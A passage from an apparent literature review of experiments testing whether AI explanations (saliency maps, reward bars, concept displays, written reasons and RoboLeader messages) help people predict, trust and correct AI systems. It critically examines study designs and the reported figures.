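These experiments suggest why a map can help people notice a wrong cue but do little to help them predict what the agent will do. Noticing the cue only requires recognising something that should have no influence, and one map may be enough for that. To predict an action, people have to know how strongly and in which direction each object in a new situation will affect the agent, and how the available actions compare. This difference fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' distinction between knowledge of relevance and knowledge of mechanism.

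Alqaraawi and colleagues identify two further difficulties specific to images. A map cannot highlight lighting or contrast, because these are properties of the whole image. When the network misses an animal, its map usually highlights very little, so people cannot see what was lacking.

The evidence that maps help little with prediction is incomplete. None of these three experiments compared people who saw both a screen and a map of the pending decision with people who saw only the screen. That comparison would better match how a person would use a map while supervising an AI.

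### Why reward bars did better

Reward bars give some information that a saliency map lacks, because the agent picks the action whose bars add up to the highest total. Suppose a driving agent predicts 6 points for speed and 1 for lane position if it accelerates, and 2 for speed and 4 for lane position if it moves right. The bars show that it will accelerate, which totals 7 points against 6 for moving right, and that the points for speed are the reason. A saliency map might highlight the car ahead whichever action the agent was about to take.

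This may also explain why people with bars did better at predicting how the agent would respond to enemy tanks. None of the six reward types in the strategy game concerned tanks, and the agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy. People without bars tended to reason as a human commander would and expected the agent to defend the city.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) followed up the Pac-Man study in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using reward bars instead of maps. They tested 127 people on agents that drove on a motorway and 159 on Pac-Man agents. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for staying in the right-hand lane. The bars significantly improved their answers in both settings, whether the moments shown were important or random.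 Clips of important moments helped only in Pac-Man.

One of the driving agents received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. The success rate for this agent was 18% with random clips and 26% with clips of important moments. It rose to 44% when people saw bars for random moments, and to 55% with bars for important ones.

Septon and colleagues offer several reasons for the better result. The bars directly show what the agent expects to gain, whereas viewers of a map have to guess how a highlighted object affects the choice. The bars are also part of the calculation by which the agent chooses, so they avoid the faithfulness problem of maps computed afterwards. The follow-up also presented the bars with still images, which are easier to study than highlighting on a video.

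The task favoured the bars too, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. They asked people to rank an agent's rewards, and the bars display almost exactly that. The study had no group with saliency maps, so comparing bars with maps means comparing two experiments with different questions. In addition, people without bars watched videos while people with bars saw still images, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the bars.

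Bars also have drawbacks. In the longer account of the strategy-game experiment, Anderson and colleagues report that people who saw bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Bars don't show which parts of the surroundings led to an expectation, either. At one decision, everyone who had only bars predicted wrongly, possibly because they did not realise how much weight the agent gave to its own health.

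### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tried a different kind of display, which shows people the surroundings the agent would have needed in order to act as they wanted. It relies on world models, which are networks that predict how a situation changes when the agent acts. The method has four steps:

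1. The user names the action they expected.
2. A forward world model predicts the situation that this action would have led to.
3. A reverse world model works back from there to an earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen the action.
4. The program draws this earlier situation, so that the user can compare it with the real one.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world. The recipes were fictional and included ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings. Participants chose an object from one list of four and a description of what had happened to it from another, which gave them a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots,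 and 37 of them also saw what the agent had expected at those moments.

| Change | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

This effect is much larger than any in the map studies, and people with the extra pictures took no longer to answer. But the design made success likely. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world, so a picture of what it expected closely resembled that world before the change, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. An ordinary picture of the original kitchen might have worked as well, but no group received one. An agent trained in varied surroundings would have less definite expectations, and its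 failures might not be caused by a single missing object.

People who saw the expected scenes also reported significantly more trust, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. They may have trusted it more because they could tell why it failed. That extra trust is reasonable if they can also correct the agent's surroundings. Singh and colleagues hope that people can learn to do this, but did not test whether they can.

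### Whether people can read the map at all

Some of the difficulty may come from the picture itself, since some of the pilot participants misread scattered highlighting. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *See What I Mean?* by showing 455 people, including some with visual impairments, heat maps of an image classifier's decisions in three colour schemes. One of the schemes, Cividis, was designed for people with colour-deficient vision.

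People with and without visual impairments performed about equally well but differed in confidence and reported effort. The Cividis colour map did not close these gaps and sometimes widened them. The similar performance is hard to interpret because average accuracy was only 51%, and changing the colours is unlikely to measurably affect accuracy on a task that almost nobody can do. Participants gave a positive answer in about 70% of the cases where it was correct and 67% of those where it was not, so they hardly distinguished between the two, yet their average confidence was 73%.

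A map may be easy to read and still be unhelpful. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, measured faithfulness was not the best predictor of such failures, so the method with the best deletion or insertion score is not necessarily the one that people will understand best.

### Why understanding does not establish better decisions

Someone who understands an agent's weakness may still not know when to overrule the agent. For example, a student who noticed that the Breakout agent used hint pixels had good reason not to use it in a game without them. But while the hints were on the screen, the agent's moves were good, and a player who overruled them because the agent used the wrong cue would probably have done worse.

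A joint decision depends on recognising the AI's errors, and this is where people's predictions were weakest. Across all groups in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people correctly predicted the network's output for 79% of the photographs it got right, but for only about 42% of those it got wrong. Suppose that people accepted an AI's advice exactly when they expected it to be right, and that these rates carried over to a two-option task with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The team's accuracy would be

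0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.72,

which is eight points below that of the AI alone. People with such a mental model predict the AI better than chance, but would do better to accept everything it recommends.

People may also not have enough time to understand the AI before they must decide. Participants in the strategy game had eight minutes for most decisions, but those with both displays still ran out of time more often than anyone else. Some good decisions don't require understanding the AI. For example, a person can check a proposed path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it.

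Of these experiments, the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues came closest to a joint decision. People earned a bonus for choosing the better agent to play for them, but they chose between whole agents after watching a few clips and never had to accept or reject a single move.

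## Laboratory experiments on decisions in chess, images and games

In the experiments below, researchers measured how well people solved puzzles, judged an AI's answers or played games. The results are easy to misread when a display gives away part of the solution, as a map of what an AI responded to when it chose a move can do. If one group sees such a map and another sees nothing, the first group may do better because the map hints at the move, even if it doesn't help them judge when to trust the AI. The clearest designs therefore show everyone the AI's answer and vary only the explanation.

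### Chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA, their method for scoring chess pieces, on forty players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly good club level. The players tried fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with one produced by SARFA, Greydanus's older method or Iyer's older method. The maps explained the move that the chess program Stockfish would play.

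| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with none, and were about ten seconds faster. The table gives no confidence intervals, but if each condition had about 150 of the 600 attempts, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

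The paper's text does not match its table. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps are "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but in the table these maps have by far the worst result, and participants solved fewer than half as many puzzles with them as with no map. Puri and colleagues also write in the introduction that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table. The ranking of the two older methods is therefore uncertain, and the main comparison may contain errors too.

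Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence about joint decisions, because the players never saw Stockfish's move and so had no advice to accept or reject. They were looking for the best move, and SARFA scores each piece by how much Stockfish's choice of move depends on it. In the example with the trapped rook and queen, highlighting the white knight gives the player a clue to the solution. Stockfish rarely gets puzzles of this difficulty wrong, so such clues were almost always good.

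A strong player's list of important pieces might have helped just as much. Puri and colleagues had such lists from three experts rated above 2200 for 100 puzzles, but used them only to evaluate the maps. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show whether players benefited from learning about the AI or from getting a hint about the puzzle.

The experiment is better evidence that the choice of score matters. All three kinds of map came from the same chess program, but one helped players and, if the table is right, the other two made them do worse. Players with Greydanus's maps were also faster than players without maps but solved fewer puzzles, so their speed was not a benefit.

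### Accepting or rejecting an image label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, avoided the problem of hints by showing everyone the AI's answer. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. About half of them worked with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of animals and everyday objects, and the rest with photographs of 120 dog breeds. One group in each half saw nothing more. The others also saw one of four displays:

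- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which highlights the small part of the image that best supports the label
- a map of the most conspicuous object, from a program that ignores the classifier
- three photographs of the predicted class that the classifier's internal features rate as most similar to the image.

The map of conspicuous objects serves as a sham explanation. The table shows how often people accepted the classifier's labels for a set of unaltered photographs, half of which it had mislabeled.

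| Display | Right labels accepted, ImageNet | Wrong labels accepted, ImageNet | Right labels accepted, dogs | Wrong labels accepted, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

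The maps did little to help people separate right labels from wrong ones. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score accepted right labels 46 points more often than wrong ones, and with Grad-CAM the gap was 49 points. On dogs, the gap was 17 points with either the confidence score alone or Grad-CAM, and 12 points with extremal perturbation, which led people to accept two thirds of the wrong labels.

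Participants also judged adversarial images, which a program had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Every label for these images was wrong, so rejecting it was always correct. On the altered dog images, people did best when they saw only the confidence score, because the explanations tended to make them agree with the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the maps highlighted a broad region of the dog's body but not the feature that distinguishes the breed. Across all dog images, altered or not, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or with similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

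On ImageNet, similar photographs worked significantly better than Grad-CAM. In one example, the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the photographs showed that lorikeets have a different pattern of colours. People could use the photographs to check the label, which is the kind of help that Fok and Weld's theory favours. All groups had seen three random photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the advantage probably came from showing photographs that were more similar to the image, or from showing them during the decision.

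In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. Every participant saw some form of explanation, so the follow-up doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on an ordinary mix of images, where the classifier is usually right. On ImageNet, the estimate was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. They compared these figures with 80.8% for an automatic rule that accepts a label if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.55, and concluded that people and AI together beat the AI alone.

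This comparison favours the people, because their estimate leaves out images with certain middling confidence scores, while the rule's score includes them. Of the remaining images, 75.2% are "easy", meaning the rule gets them right, and 7.6% are "hard", meaning it gets them wrong. If the rule is right on half of the other 17.3%, it scores about 84% on the same images. People with confidence scores alone would then do only slightly better than the rule, while people with heat maps would still have a clearer lead. But the conspicuous-object map was among those that beat the rule's published score by roughly six to eight points, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what the classifier responded to.

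On dogs, the same reweighting moved the similar photographs from one of the worst displays to the best, at 82.9%. People who saw them accepted 97% of the correct labels that the classifier was confident about, compared with 87% for people who saw only the confidence score. Such labels make up 71% of the ordinary mix, so accepting more of them raised the overall result even though people had become worse at spotting errors.

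The experiment also tested some common automatic measures of map quality, which give a map a higher score when it highlights the part of the image where a person has marked the object. These scores correlated only weakly with how often people decided correctly (0.22 at most).

### Real and faulty maps with the same predictions

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made some of their maps deliberately bad. They asked 1,058 people to guess someone's age from a photograph. Most participants saw a model's guess first, and some also saw one of three maps:

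- The real map came from the model itself, and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- The misleading map came from another model, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background gave away the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- The random map highlighted an area near the edge of the photograph.

All three accompanied the same guesses from the same good model, so the groups differed only in the map.

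| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from a model named "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

The model alone had an error of 8.5 years. Seeing its guess helped people, but none of the maps significantly changed their accuracy or how close they stayed to the guess. People's errors were smaller with better maps, and Chu and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about one year, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Even so, giving the model a name and a face worked as well as the real map, although neither explains how the model works.

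People noticed the bad maps but rarely acted on them. They rated explanations with real maps as easier to understand and more reasonable than those with random maps (5.37 versus 4.71 out of 7). One participant said the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

That reaction was sensible in this experiment, because the guesses were equally good whichever map appeared with them. Someone who distrusted the model because of a random map would probably have done worse. The result is more worrying for real use, where a map that highlights the wall may mean the model relies on the wall.

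### Explanations without the label

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the names of the predicted classes, so people had to judge predictions from the explanations. It ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, using bird photographs and ImageNet. It tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be understandable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heat map is part of its calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with example patches from their training data.

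In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

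People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every test. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe predictions, and call this confirmation bias. The design does not fully support this conclusion, because every group saw explanations. A group without them would have had nothing to base its answers on, since the names were hidden. People who answer "correct" whenever they are unsure would produce the same figures. The explanations clearly did not make the errors apparent to people, but they may not have caused people to believe the predictions.

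Another task comes closer to separating information about the AI from hints about the answer. People saw four possible classes for one image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier's choice was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also had to say which class the classifier had chosen, and they identified it 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave people some idea of the classifier's choice but almost no help in finding the correct class when that choice was wrong.

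*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how Kim and colleagues tested the methods that use example patches. Participants had to give detailed ratings of vague qualities such as similarity, and they did not see the numbers that these classifiers use to weigh each match. The figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore underestimate what people could learn from the full explanations. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. The criticism applies less to the heat maps.

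Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Reasons for an answer persuade people

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. All participants who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and could earn an extra bonus only by scoring above 90%, which they could not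 do by copying the AI.

People working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone in every condition, including the one without explanations, so the explanations were not the reason for this complementarity. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people did about 5% better with highlighted words than with the confidence score alone. Most of the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes taught participants to be careful.

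To reduce overreliance, some displays also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, either always or only when the AI was less confident. Highlighting them only at low confidence made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but did not significantly improve accuracy. This may be because the AI also made some mistakes with high confidence.

Only some of the displays contained information about the AI. For the reviews, most of the highlights came from LIME, an attribution method that estimates what influenced the classifier. For the LSAT, one of the researchers shortened a textbook's explanations of the correct answers and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones. These texts did not describe how the AI had reached its answer, yet they had a similar effect on acceptance. People may therefore have responded to seeing a reason for the answer, whether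 or not it was the AI's own reason.

On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Revealing the answer before the explanation

A person's decision can change because of the AI's answer, its explanation or both. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by revealing the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their 27 participants, all master's students, solved up to 16 puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. At each stage they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and could change their answer.

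| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing anything from the AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people significantly more accurate but not more confident. Its explanation made them significantly more confident but not more accurate.

Participants saw heat maps in one half of the experiment and written explanations in the other. To make a heat map, a program blacked out small squares of the puzzle and measured how much a neural network's score for its answer changed. The map did not show whether an area counted for or against the answer. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, which the researchers asked to choose an answer and explain its logic. These explanations are arguments about the puzzle and may not describe how the model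 reached its answer. The figures in the table combine results for heat maps and written explanations, so they don't measure the effect of heat maps alone.

In 206 trials, the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, 34% of participants' answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 65% to 62%. The explanations therefore did not help people decide whether to trust their own answer or the AI's, although the sample is small. Participants had also chosen an answer before seeing the explanation, which may have made them less willing to change it.

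In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups solved similar puzzles, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. People working alone solved 24.6%. The groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a heat map, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

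Written explanations worked much better in a third experiment, in which 80 people answered LSAT questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six out of ten.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
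| With the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation accepted more of its right advice (89.2%) and corrected more of its wrong advice (47.5%). By the team-accuracy formula, they were right about 72.5% of the time (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 ≈ 0.725), compared with 60% for the AI alone. The gain in accuracy was significant. The evidence for the gain in corrections is less clear, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a copying error.

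This result shows that explanations can help, but not that showing people what an AI attends to helps. The reader of an LSAT question has the whole text and can check an argument against it step by step. The expert explanations, from Bansal and colleagues' study, may have done worse because a person wrote some of them specifically to support wrong answers. A language model's argument for its own mistake may contain a more obvious flaw.

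### Concepts with and without maps

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used models that describe an image in terms of human concepts before making a prediction. A model for skin images, for example, first estimates whether features such as "plaque" or "scale" are present, then uses these estimates to predict whether the condition is malignant. Users can view the estimates and change them with a slider to see whether the prediction changes.

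Twelve doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. All saw the model's conclusion and its concepts and could use the sliders. Half also saw saliency maps. Accuracy was 75.0% without the maps and 81.7% with them. The difference, four diagnoses out of 60, was not significant (p = 0.09, one-sided test for improvement). The model was right on seven of the ten images.

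Both groups saw the same conclusions and concepts, so this comparison isolates the effect of the maps fairly well. But it measures only what maps add to an already detailed explanation. The maps may also have changed how doctors used the rest of the display. Doctors with maps moved the sliders 11 times in total, compared with 82 times for those without.

In a larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a more accurate or a less accurate model. Players who saw the model's concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only its advice. With the better model, accuracy was 91.0% with concepts and 84.6% without them. With the worse model, it was 81.4% and 78.1% (p = 0.042 for both models together, again one-sided).

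The concepts in blackjack included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, which a player needs to know to choose a move. The display saved players some counting, so the improvement may have come from having this information rather than from learning what the model relied on.

Adding sliders and maps to the advice and concepts did not consistently raise scores further. With the better model, players who had all four scored about 83%, less than those who had only the advice and concepts. With the worse model, players who had all four did better than those with only the advice and concepts, scoring 83.5% if they did not use the sliders and 86.6% if they did. Because the sliders and maps were added together, the results do not show what the maps contributed.

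### Advice and teamwork in games

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations for advice over a series of decisions. The 28 participants drove a taxi around a grid representing New York and earned points by finding passengers. At each step, an AI predicted demand in every square and recommended a move. Each participant played twelve steps with one display and twelve with another.

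One display consisted of five saliency maps from LIME, which showed how each type of input had influenced the advice. The other, ADESSE, had three parts:

- a heat map that combined the predicted number of passengers in each square with the number of free taxis
- an arrow in every square for the move the AI would recommend there, darker where the choice mattered more
- a short list of the inputs that had most influenced the predicted demand in a chosen square.

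With ADESSE, players took about 27% less time to choose a move, a significant difference (p = 0.007). They also averaged more points (98.2 against 90.2), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The paper's summary still presents the higher reward as a finding. Players rated ADESSE higher on all seven satisfaction questions.

Much of ADESSE gives players extra help rather than explaining what the AI responded to. The heat map shows where passengers are likely to be, which is useful to any taxi driver, and the arrows give extra advice for later moves. The players may have earned more because they had better information about the city or could plan further ahead. They may have been faster because they had one map to read instead of five. No group received advice alone, so the experiment cannot show whether either display was better than none. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how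 often players followed the advice but do not include this in their results, so it is unclear whether the players became better at judging it.

In some games, the AI acts alongside the person instead of giving advice. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied this in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players have to prepare dishes in a shared kitchen without getting in each other's way. The agent first chooses a task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and then the movements to carry it out. A program turned the chosen task into a message, such as "I want to put onion in pot", which players either read or heard.

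The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, played four rounds of 80 seconds. Players who received messages averaged 114.2 points, compared with 125.0 for those who did not, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Scores improved by 11.2 points per round among players who heard the messages, 8.0 among those who read them and 5.4 among those who had none, but these differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect effects of this size.

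The messages came directly from the agent's choice of task, so they were faithful when they appeared, and they did not reveal a correct answer. But they described what the agent was about to do, not which parts of the kitchen had led to that choice. In the transparency model used for military interfaces, this is level 1 information about intentions, without the reasoning of level 2. The messages could also become outdated within seconds, because the agent sometimes switched tasks halfway through. Several players who were shown written messages did not notice them until later rounds, so the experiment partly measured whether people can read explanations while playing a fast game.

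## Simulated missions and driving with systems that show what they considered

A person who supervises a convoy or an automated car usually has other duties, which limit the attention they can give to a display of the system's reasons. Simulator studies recreate this situation and often measure trust, workload and situation awareness as well as decisions.

### The convoy task

The two convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues each had 60 participants, who were students and local residents in Florida with an average age of 21. Each operator completed three simulated missions of about 30 minutes. Besides choosing routes, operators watched camera feeds for threats, answered questions about their surroundings, and read messages that arrived about every 30 seconds, some of them meant for other units. Once an operator acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they accepted or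 rejected it, so they could take their time deciding. The researchers dismissed five people who fell asleep, which probably removed some of the least attentive operators from the results.

RoboLeader's messages came in three versions, and each version went to 20 operators in each experiment:

- **Advice only.** The message announced that RoboLeader recommended a change of path.
- **Reasons.** The message also named the hazard and the purpose of the detour, as in "Reroute to avoid Dense Fog".
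- **Reasons and ages.** The message also gave the time since RoboLeader had received the report, such as "TOR: 1" for one hour.

In the first experiment, the map showed one hazard icon on the planned route for each decision. The messages with reasons contained the same hazard, so operators learned nothing new about the world from them except, in the third version, the age of the report.

### Reasons helped operators who knew little about the detour

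Operators in the first experiment had no information about the detour except an assurance that it was at least as safe as the planned route. The table shows their average results.

| Message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Route score (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 |
| Reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 |
| Reasons and ages | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 |

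Operators who saw reasons accepted about a third as much wrong advice as those who saw only the advice (p = .001). They also rejected slightly more right advice, but that difference was not significant. The reasons therefore did more than make operators sceptical of all advice. Operators without reasons accepted 93% of right advice and 54% of wrong advice, a gap of 39 percentage points, compared with a gap of 72 points for those who saw reasons.

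The gain in route score was not quite statistically significant (p = .053). Another table in the report gives the average score with reasons as 15.90, not 15.70, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. All three groups scored above the 12 that RoboLeader would have scored alone.

The individual results follow the same pattern. Of the 17 operators who accepted none of the six wrong recommendations, 15 had seen reasons, with or without ages. Of the eight who accepted all of them, six had seen only the advice.

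Naming the hazard probably helped busy operators by giving them one specific thing to compare with the commander's messages. This benefit fits Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument about real and ideal reasoners.

Some of the acceptance of wrong advice, which Wright and colleagues call complacent behaviour, may have been caution. Operators believed that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so they expected wrong advice to lead to an unnecessary detour, not extra danger. Wright acknowledges that they had no strong reason to reject the detour. The high error rate when the system gave no reasons may partly reflect a sensible preference for the safer choice.

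### Why an added detail brought the errors back

Operators who saw the age of each report as well as the reasons accepted an average of 2.65 pieces of wrong advice, more than twice as many as those who saw only the reasons (p = .016). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice fell from 72 points to 50.

The workload results give little support to overload as the explanation, although Wright and colleagues had predicted that more detail would eventually cause it. Operators who saw ages as well as reasons reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only reasons, and the ages added only a few characters of text.

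Wright and colleagues favour ambiguity as the explanation. Operators knew what the number meant, but nobody had told them how to use it. They may have deferred to RoboLeader because they were unsure whether a report from an hour ago was still good. The number also hardly varied, so it was nearly useless for telling right advice from wrong. In the messages that Wright prints, the age is one hour in 15 of the 18 cases, two hours in two and three hours in one.

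A recent timestamp might also have made a report look reliable even when a newer message from the commander contradicted it. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from ambiguity. Including a group that had learned how to use the reports' ages, or using reports whose ages varied more, would have helped separate the two.

Operators in this group varied widely around the average. Twelve people in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had seen the ages. The added detail did not stop these six from spotting bad advice, but several others in their group accepted most of the wrong recommendations.

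Decision times provide little further evidence of complacency. Operators who saw reasons alone were the quickest when they accepted wrong advice, but they did so least often. The times are also less trustworthy than the counts of right and wrong decisions, because the report's figures for them are inconsistent. For operators without reasons, one table gives an average of 3.82 seconds for all responses to wrong advice, but more than seven seconds for acceptances and rejections separately.

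### More knowledge about the detour changed the result

The second experiment had 60 new operators. Their maps also showed two hazard icons for each detour, and RoboLeader's reasons covered all three hazards, with a letter showing the weight of each.

| Message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Route score (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
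| Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 |
| Reasons and ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 |

None of the differences between the messages was significant. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice was 52 points with advice only, 53 with reasons, and 49 with reasons and ages. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate benefit, but it should have detected an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

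Even without the reasons, operators accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, so the reasons also had less to improve. Most of the operators' errors were rejections of correct advice, and the reasons did not reduce these.

The extra icons seem to have made operators more inclined to reject any detour. Operators who saw only advice accepted wrong advice about 38 percentage points less often than their counterparts in the first experiment, and right advice 24 points less often. Because RoboLeader was right twice as often as it was wrong, these two changes roughly cancelled out, and the two groups' route scores did not differ significantly. Operators who saw reasons had significantly lower route scores than their counterparts in the first experiment (13.30 against 15.90 in the report's comparison, p = .003).

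Wright attributes this to operators now seeing two hazards on the detour and only one on the planned route, which gave them more reasons to reject the advice than to accept it. Wright therefore warns that the comparison between the experiments is not even-handed. Operators in the first experiment had seen none of the detour's hazards, so the comparison is also between no information about them and some, rather than between less and more.

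The content of the messages may have added to the problem. In all 18 printed messages, the hazard on the planned route has the highest weight regardless of its type, so fog sometimes outweighs gunfire and sometimes ranks below it. In 10 of the 18, RoboLeader recommends a road with a possible bomb or gunfire to avoid fog, a roadblock or an area without radio contact. An operator who saw these priorities, or just the icons behind them, could reasonably conclude that the advice was bad. Some of the rejections counted as errors may therefore have been sound judgments.

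Wright and colleagues conclude that the ages again encouraged complacency, but the evidence is weak because the rise in wrong acceptances from 0.90 to 1.50 was not significant. They also cite reduced performance, although the operators who saw ages had a slightly higher route score than the other two groups. The harm was clearer in the camera task, where these operators spotted about 40 threats, compared with about 48 for those who saw reasons alone. The longer messages may have distracted them from the cameras.

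Differences between people mattered more in this experiment. Operators with better working memory accepted wrong advice less often, and those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were less prone to complacency chose better routes.

### Awareness, trust and workload did not track good decisions

During the missions, Wright and colleagues measured situation awareness by asking operators what the convoy had just passed, why they were on their current route, and how safe the route would be.

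In the first experiment, operators who saw the ages scored higher on perceiving their surroundings than operators who saw reasons alone (3.85 against 0.10, p = .019). They also gave the best answers about the safety of the route, although the overall difference was only marginally significant. Yet they accepted more wrong advice. One explanation Wright and colleagues offer is that these operators watched their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. A display can apparently improve situation awareness without improving the decisions it is meant to support.

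Seeing reasons as well as advice did not significantly affect how operators answered questions about why they were on their current route. All operators, including those who saw only advice, had to answer six of these questions in each mission. Being prompted to think about reasons may have reduced the difference between the groups.

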